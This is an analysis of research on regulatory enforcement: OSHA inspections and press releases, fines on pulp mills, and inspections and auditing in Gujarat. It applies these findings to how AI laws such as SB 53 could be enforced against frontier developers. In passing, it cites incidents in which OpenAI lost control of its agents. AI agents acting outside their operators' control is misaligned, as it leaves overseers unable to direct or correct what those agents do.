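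The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 18 percent. Injury costs fell by 26 percent, with an interval of about 8 to 51 percent. The decline in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or closed firms. Their estimate for sales was less precise, and they could not rule out a loss of about 8 percent.

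Levine estimates very roughly that one inspection saves $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. That figure assumes that all injury costs fell by 26 percent. If they fell by only 9.4 percent, as the number of injuries did, the saving would be about $86,000.

The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random selection. They had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms, which may have included some that the agency selected but never visited. The study also covers only single-site firms with at least ten employees, and it doesn't measure whether the threat of inspection changed how other firms behaved.

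Other research also mostly finds that inspections help. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled European and North American studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. Compliance also seemed to improve, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Many of the pooled studies lacked random selection, so the smaller California estimate is probably more reliable.

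The effect of an inspection seems to depend heavily on what inspectors examine. California requires employers to have a written program for preventing injuries. RAND, a research organization, found that injury rates fell by more than 20 percent over two years where inspectors looked beyond the document and cited failures to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Inspectors cited such failures in only about 5 percent of inspections. In another 20 percent, they cited only the requirement to have a written program, which carried a $150 fine. RAND's John Mendeloff told the trade magazine ISHN that the program had a limited effect mainly because inspectors often read the document and stopped there. Some of the drop in injuries may be ordinary recovery after a bad year, since inspectors didn't choose at random which workplaces to cite.

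### Naming one violator to reach its neighbors

OSHA and its state counterparts can't inspect most workplaces. A 2017 draft of Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* reports that they made 75,000 inspections in 2016 and had 8 million workplaces to cover. At that rate, each workplace would get a visit about once a century.

In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to expect the extra publicity.

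In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but the rule called for a press release only about the first. If factories near the one above the cutoff then break fewer safety rules than factories near the one below it, publicity is the likely reason. Johnson also checked that violators just above and just below the cutoff had similar histories of inspections and violations.

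Regional offices followed the rule only loosely, so in the main comparison, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by just 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometers of a violator just above the cutoff than at those near a violator just below it. Because crossing the cutoff led to an extra release only about a quarter of the time, Johnson divided 0.40 by 0.24 to estimate the effect of a release itself. The result is about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73 percent drop from the usual 2.3.

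The drop was about 30 percent within 50 kilometers. Serious accidents also became less common near publicized violators. But the size of these effects is uncertain, and the standard error for the 50-kilometer estimate implies a range of about 8 to 52 percent.

Employers may have worried more about their own workers than about OSHA. Nearby workplaces improved in areas with strong unions, but Johnson found no improvement where unions were weak. Employers also reduced violations of rules that the publicized firm hadn't broken, so they weren't only learning which rules OSHA cared about. The most likely explanation is that workers with bargaining power used the news to demand safer conditions.

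The evidence on the publicized firm itself is weaker. Later inspections found fewer violations there, but when Johnson excluded inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

### How one press release came to equal 210 inspections

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* gives the main numbers behind this estimate. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA made about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometers, and these found 30 percent fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. These numbers give a result of 194 (311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48), and rounding probably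 explains most of the difference from 210.

The true figure could be very different. Johnson's 2017 draft put it at 40 or more. The draft also cites a range of 28 to 48 percent for the effect of an inspection, and using 28 percent raises the figure from 194 to 333. If the drop in violations was anywhere between 8 and 52 percent, the figure is between about 50 and 340. The comparison is also based on violations rather than injuries. Inspections seem to reduce violations by far more than they reduce injuries (about 9 percent), so some of the violations employers fix probably weren't very dangerous.

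Press releases also depend on inspections, because OSHA has to find a serious violation before it can publicize one. Johnson says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming* that only about 1 percent of inspections led to fines of $40,000 or more. Taken literally, these figures imply that 1,000 inspections would produce ten releases, which would have the same effect as another 2,100 inspections. The real gain would be smaller, since releases about neighboring factories reach many of the same employers, who may also get used to them. But even a quarter of that gain would increase the effect of the original inspections by about half.

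Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA until 2008, told Safety+Health that too many other things affect workplace safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. Johnson's design largely avoids this problem, because those other things should be similar on both sides of the cutoff. Foulke's stronger objection is that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 fine gets no press release, even if its workplace is more dangerous than one with a single large fine.

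### Which workplaces to inspect

The third study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), looks for a way to prevent more injuries with the same number of inspections. It examined a federal program that listed workplaces with high injury rates. Each year about 3,500 of the worst went on OSHA's main list. If a local office couldn't inspect all the listed workplaces in its area, software picked some at random to inspect.

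This time the researchers had the lists, so they could compare workplaces selected by the lottery with those that were not. According to the study's online appendix, the sample had 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010, and some workplaces appeared in several years. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that made someone miss work) over five years, a 9 percent reduction. The result is close to the California estimate, although it comes from a different regulator and a better comparison group.

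The researchers then used machine learning to simulate other ways of choosing targets. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the researchers predicted that a visit would prevent the most. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries. The second rule is more practical because a regulator can forecast injuries without first running an experiment to estimate how much inspections help. The benefits were similar when the researchers used only data that OSHA would have had at the time.

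Part of the gain probably comes from looking at the number of injuries instead of the rate. Suppose a plant with 50 workers has six injuries a year, or 12 per 100 workers, while a plant with 500 workers has 40, or eight per 100. OSHA's list would rank the small plant higher. But an inspection that prevents 9 percent of injuries would prevent about half an injury a year at the small plant and 3.6 at the large one. Some of that advantage disappears if the large plant takes much longer to inspect.

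OSHA never used these rules, so the benefits are predictions. Employers who understood the new system might report fewer injuries, or take less care if they expected to rank low. The old program provides little evidence about this risk, because workplaces learned they were on the list only when an inspector arrived. Employers also supplied the injury data, although OSHA audited some of it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone misses firms that underreport injuries and those with hazards that have "not yet caused grave harm."

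The three studies are compatible because they measure different benefits. By the 2023 estimate, 1,000 inspections prevent about 2,400 serious injuries over five years, and better targeting might raise that to 4,800. Publicity also leads to improvements at other workplaces, which neither inspection study set out to measure. But OSHA's press releases came out of a program of routine inspections, and employers who read them knew that an inspector might visit them too, so the press release study doesn't show that a regulator can rely on a few well-publicized cases alone.

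### A missing guardrail and a missing test

An OSHA inspector can see that a guardrail is missing, but a visitor to an AI developer's office wouldn't see that staff had skipped a cyberattack test. RAND's findings suggest that reading a developer's published safety framework would achieve little, much like checking whether a factory has a written safety program. To be effective, inspectors would have to examine test logs and ask engineers which tests they ran. The American frontier laws don't provide for routine visits of this kind by state officials, although the private auditors that Illinois requires from 2028 could do some of this work.

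It would also be hard to tell whether enforcement had worked. If developers report more incidents after an enforcement action, their safety may have worsened, or they may be keeping better records, as the manufacturing plants did in the 1980s. The California researchers had a separate source of data in workers' compensation claims. The closest equivalent for AI is disclosure by victims such as Hugging Face, but many near misses have no victim.

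Choosing developers at random for inspection wouldn't settle the question either. With five inspected developers and five uninspected ones, the confidence interval would be about nine times as wide as in the California study, assuming the developers varied as much as the California firms did. An estimated 9 percent improvement would then have a margin of error of about 70 percentage points.

### Publicity for companies already in the news

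One OSHA press release has the effect of so many inspections partly because it reaches so many employers, whereas a frontier AI developer has perhaps nine peers. If publicity about one developer reduced violations by 30 percent at each of the others, and an inspection reduced them by 48 percent at the inspected company, the publicity would have about the same effect as six inspections. That would still be valuable to an office that can run only two deep investigations a year.

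Even six may be too optimistic. Local readers learned something new from OSHA's releases, which covered employers that rarely made the news. By the time California sued OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack had been in the news for months, so other developers would have learned little from a press release repeating the story.

An investigation could still uncover facts nobody outside the company knew, such as a skipped safety test. Those facts might matter most to the developer's own staff. Skilled AI engineers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so they may have the kind of bargaining power unions gave workers in Johnson's study. This is a guess, since nobody has tested it on AI companies.

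California gives up some of this benefit by anonymizing its annual reports on AI incidents and employee complaints. The attorney general could instead publish the main findings whenever a case under SB 53 ends in a penalty above a set amount. A fixed rule would make it harder for a developer to claim that officials had singled it out for publicity. Waiting until the case ends would avoid one risk of OSHA's approach, which could publicize a fine before the employer had a chance to contest it.

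### Too few disasters to learn from

The 2023 targeting model could learn from thousands of workplaces where injuries were common. If 2.4 injuries are 9 percent of the total, a typical workplace on OSHA's lists would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years without an inspection. Frontier AI has about ten developers and no publicly known catastrophe of the kind SB 53 is meant to prevent, so no statistical model can predict from that record which developer is most likely to cause one.

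Smaller incidents, such as the 80 or more times OpenAI lost control of its agents, would provide more data. But if investigators chose targets by counting these incidents, they might pursue the company that discloses incidents most candidly rather than the most dangerous one.

With so few developers, the harder choice is which promises to check. Random selection did worse than targeting by predicted risk in the OSHA simulation, but it lets an office estimate how many promises were broken overall. Suppose ten developers have each promised 20 tests. If engineers check 20 of the 200 at random and find that three never took place, the best estimate is that about 30 are missing overall. An office that follows only leaks and news reports can't make even this rough estimate. Developers also can't predict which tests will be selected at random.

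Choosing every investigation at random would waste time when an employee has already provided good evidence of a breach. An office that can carry out four in-depth investigations a year could use three to follow such leads and choose the fourth by lottery. The lottery could give some promises higher odds than others, since failing to test for biological weapons risk could do far more damage than updating a framework late.

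## Pollution fines and inspectors' discretion

Large American mills must measure what they discharge into rivers and report it every month, so researchers can see violations even where no inspector has visited. This makes pollution law useful for studying how a fine on one plant affects other plants. Research on pollution also tests how well officials use their discretion to choose whom to inspect and punish.

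### A fine on one mill and violations at the others

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills were in 23 jurisdictions, 15 run by state agencies and eight by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They violated their limits on two common water pollutants 423 times. Regulators inspected the mills 2,132 times and issued 44 formal notices or orders, but imposed only 24 fines.

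The study compared how likely a mill was to exceed its limits in the year after any mill in its state was fined and at other times. It controlled for differences between mills, such as size and how often regulators usually inspected them. A fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64 percent in the following year. The estimated reduction in the second year was 27 percent, which was not statistically significant. The fined mill improved only slightly more than other mills in the state, so nearly all the benefit came from general deterrence.

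Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on any mill. An additional inspection reduced violations at the inspected mill over the next year, but in the model's units this effect was only about a third of a fine's effect on each mill in the state. With about nine mills per jurisdiction, one fine reduced violations very roughly as much as 25 inspections.

The estimate for inspections, though, depends heavily on a statistical correction. Regulators tend to inspect mills they already suspect, so without the correction, inspections appear to increase violations. The estimate for fines is more robust, since a comparison without any controls gives almost the same result, with violations 62 percent lower in years after a fine than in other years.

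### Why modest fines worked on the mills

The fines averaged $48,000, and regulators imposed about one for every 18 violations, so a violation cost a mill about $2,700 in fines on average. Few mills would install expensive equipment to save $2,700. But Shimshack and Ward attribute violations to everyday choices about production, maintenance and attention, so many were probably cheap to prevent. A fine may also have hurt a mill through bad publicity or worse relations with its regulator.

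The size of a fine mattered much less than whether the regulator imposed one. A 1 percent larger fine reduced violations by 0.11 percent, which implies that doubling a fine would reduce them by about 7 percent. This estimate is based on just 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000.

These results suggest that a modest fine could persuade AI developers to meet cheap duties, such as filing a report on time. They give much less reason to think that such a fine would deter the developer in the earlier example, which saves $5 million by skipping a test.

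The mills also could not easily hide a violation, because they had to report it themselves and an employee who falsified a report risked prison. They didn't know whether the regulator would act on a violation, and a fine on a neighboring mill was evidence that it would. If a state fined one AI developer for skipping a test, other developers would learn that the state punishes breaches it knows about, but not that it can find concealed ones.

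Only eight of the 23 jurisdictions imposed any of these fines, and a state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in ways the records might not show, such as more warning calls from officials. The study would then overstate the effect of the fines. Ordinary recovery after a bad spell is a less likely explanation for the change, because fines came more than five months after the violation on average, while a mill's bad spells usually faded within about three.

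### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat would gain by inspecting more plants and finding more violations to punish. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, 481 plants were in the group due for extra inspections and 479 were in the comparison group. A lottery decided which plants in the first group received the extra visits, so officials could not choose. The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections.

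Plants that received extra inspections complied only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues reject two possible explanations, that the regulator failed to impose sanctions and that it followed up the extra inspections differently. They think the extra inspections mostly went to the wrong plants. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections that officials chose, and inspecting a plant that is close to its limit can't reduce pollution much.

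To estimate what officials' judgment was worth, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has some information about each plant and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to fit the model and found that officials concentrated their visits heavily. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

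Yet the researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose five of 100 plants pollute far above the limit and the office can inspect ten. Random inspections would reach an average of 0.5 of the five extreme polluters. If officials choose three times as well as chance, they would reach an average of 1.5, a large improvement that still misses most of the worst plants. Better monitoring would help find the others, and the researchers conclude that it would reduce emissions.

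Random inspections reduced injuries in California's workplaces, but Cal/OSHA selected workplaces at random only within dangerous industries. Its officials had already used what they knew to decide which workplaces could be selected.

The threefold advantage comes from a simulation that assumes officials try to reduce pollution as much as they can, so it estimates the value of honest discretion and can't show how much harm favoritism would do. The experiment gives some evidence that officials weren't systematically protecting the worst polluters, since they found more of them than a lottery did. They could still have spared a few well-connected plants.

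### Paying auditors differently

Gujarat also found a way to get more accurate information about pollution. Plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and many audits falsely reported compliance. In a trial described by 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programs, auditors received a fixed payment and other experts rechecked a random sample of their work. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the plants polluted less. In January 2015, the regulator revised its rules to assign auditors to plants at random, pay them a set fee and have academic experts check their work.

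Illinois's audits of frontier developers will lack most of these protections, since each developer picks its own auditor and the law provides for no routine rechecking. Gujarat's experience suggests that many of these audits could be falsely favorable. Rechecking an AI audit would cost more than measuring a factory's smoke again, but an engineer could pick a few promised tests from each report and ask to see the logs.

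### Heavier penalties for repeat violators

Regulators can also use past violations to judge where enforcement will do the most good. The EPA labels plants that repeatedly break air pollution rules "high priority violators" and exposes them to high fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated how much this helps. Its sample covered 107,705 plants, according to a summary by the researcher Eduarda Miller Figueiredo.

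A hypothetical plant will exceed its pollution limit this year and next unless it makes a $50,000 repair after the first violation. If each violation brings a $30,000 fine, the second fine is cheaper than the repair, so the plant pollutes in both years and pays $60,000. If the first fine is $5,000 and the second is $55,000, the fines for two violations still total $60,000, but the repair is cheaper than the second fine. The plant therefore makes the repair, pollutes for only one year and pays $5,000 in fines. A plant that had a single accident would also be fined only $5,000.

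Blundell and colleagues modeled plants that make this kind of choice about when to invest in cleaner equipment. They estimated how burdensome plants found investment, fines and the high-priority label, then simulated a regulator that ignored a plant's history. If fines stayed constant, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To prevent that increase, fines would have to rise by 519 percent, to more than six times their original level.

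These effects are very large, but they come from a model in which plants plan ahead and understand how the regulator will treat them. The students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment responded to a similar scheme less strongly than theory predicted. The simulation also compares escalation with penalties that ignore history, so it doesn't show that a regulator can neglect first violations, and escalation can't begin until a plant has a bad record.

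A known rule for treating repeat violators more harshly leaves less room for favoritism than case-by-case judgment, because a plant's record determines its treatment. Officials can still help a favored plant by not recording its first violation.

New York and Illinois escalate penalties in a simple way by setting a higher cap for repeat violations, though even that cap would not outweigh a $5 million saving. Timing is also a bigger problem than in air pollution, where a plant may run the same equipment for many years. If the higher cap applies only after a court has penalized the first violation, a developer could release several more models while the first case is pending.

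### What managers remember about other firms' fines

Fines can deter other firms only if managers hear about them. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan chose eight serious cases that the EPA had publicized in the second half of 2000. In one, a steel company settled by paying a $9 million penalty and agreeing to spend $85 million on pollution controls. The researchers then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas.

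Only 42 percent recognized the case from their own industry, but 89 percent could recall at least one fine on another company. Sixty-three percent said their firm had at some point acted in response to a penalty on another company. Usually it had reviewed its existing program, although about a third of firms had installed new equipment. The researchers estimate that 10 to 20 percent had responded to the particular case they were asked about.

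The managers had only a vague idea of the penalties. Of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case, 68 percent gave a figure about ten times too low. Managers who could describe specific cases were more likely to report that their firm had acted, but those who thought that violators were likely to be caught and fined were not. Yet knowing about cases had little connection with seeing a higher risk.

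Thornton and colleagues conclude that penalties mostly remind firms to check their own compliance and reassure them that competitors who cheat get punished. After learning the actual penalty, 85 percent of the managers considered it reasonable. This fits the idea of reassurance and gives some support to Chester Bowles's belief that most firms will comply as long as the cheats are caught.

The survey is weaker evidence than the mills' monthly reports because firms described their own good behavior. It also compared managers' current views of the risk with actions their firms might have taken years earlier, when those views could have been different. And it took place more than 25 years after serious environmental enforcement began in the United States. The researchers say individual penalties may matter more in a new program, which is the situation AI enforcers are in.

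*Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005) draws on longer interviews at 35 chemical and electroplating facilities. Years of steady inspection and enforcement influenced firms far more than any single penalty, whether against them or another firm, which supports broad enforcement. Large firms worried much less about enforcement than small and medium-sized ones did. That is discouraging for frontier AI, where the developers are large, although many chemical companies that cared about their reputations did more than the law required.

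Another survey gives more weight to a firm's own experience. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* asked managers at businesses covered by the Clean Water Act to choose between hypothetical scenarios, and found that past penalties on their own facility were an important influence. Among the mills, any additional effect on the fined mill was too small to detect, but the data included only 24 fines, so a real effect could easily have been missed.

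The mills seem to have paid closer attention to one another's fines than the surveyed firms did. About 70 percent of the surveyed facilities had fewer than 100 employees, and news of a penalty often didn't spread widely. Of 40 EPA press releases that the researchers checked, only ten received wide coverage, generally because of a fine above $4 million or a prison sentence of more than 41 months. Frontier developers are more like the mills because they follow one another closely.

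### How discretion can hide favoritism and neglect

Much of this research supports selective enforcement. One fine improved compliance across a state, and officials in Gujarat chose targets far better than a lottery did. But discretion also lets officials do nothing without having to explain why. Mills violated their limits in all 23 jurisdictions, yet 15 of those jurisdictions imposed no fines for these violations in nine years. The violations there may have been minor or ended after a telephone call, or officials may have wanted to protect a large local employer. The lack of fines is consistent with any of these explanations.

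The effects of inaction can spread from one firm to others, as deterrence does. Shimshack and Ward reason that mills expect less punishment after they see violations go unpunished. If a state attorney general drops a well-known complaint against one AI developer, other developers may conclude that they have little to fear.

Rules against favoritism also have a drawback. Shimshack and Ward explain that a Supreme Court ruling required the EPA to choose mills for routine inspections by neutral criteria, such as location and the time since the last visit. Regulators could still inspect a mill when they had specific evidence of a violation. Neutral criteria protect plants from an official with a grudge, but they also make each routine inspection less productive if American officials know as much about their plants as Gujarat's do.

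A few random inspections can reveal whether officials are using their discretion well. In Gujarat, if inspections chosen by lottery had found as many extreme polluters as those officials chose themselves, that would have meant officials were choosing no better than chance or were avoiding the worst plants. An AI office that makes one random investigation a year would need many years to make such a comparison. It could more easily publish its reasons, leaving out trade secrets, whenever it closes a public complaint without acting. Developers and critics could then see whether it treats similar cases alike.

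### What AI enforcers have and what they lack

The table compares AI enforcers' position in early December 2026 with the conditions that helped pollution regulators.

| Condition | California (SB 53) | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable information about breaches | Mostly developers' own documents and reports | The same, plus audits in Illinois from 2028 | Can demand records and test models |
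| Penalties above a $5 million saving | No, unless a court counts several violations | No, unless a court counts several violations | Yes |
| A record of penalizing developers | No public penalty | Laws not yet in force | No public penalty |
| Higher maximum for repeat violations | No | Yes | No |
| Few firms, all likely to hear of a penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission comes closest to meeting the conditions for selective enforcement, but it has yet to show that it will use its strongest powers. California's attorney general can sue under general law, as in the OpenAI case, to seek stronger remedies than SB 53 allows.

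The most serious gap is in information, particularly in the American states. Gujarat's officials chose plants to inspect better than a lottery did because they had at least some idea which ones were dirty. A new AI office has no past test results or earlier inspections. Until it has better information, its judgment may be little better than a random choice among developers.

The mills' response to fines suggests that the first penalty under SB 53 could have a large effect, since no developer yet knows whether the state will seek one. A missing transparency report would be a good first case if one arose, because lawyers could prove the breach without help from engineers. Such a case would give developers reason to take their paperwork seriously, but it would not show them whether the state could prove that a company had skipped a test.
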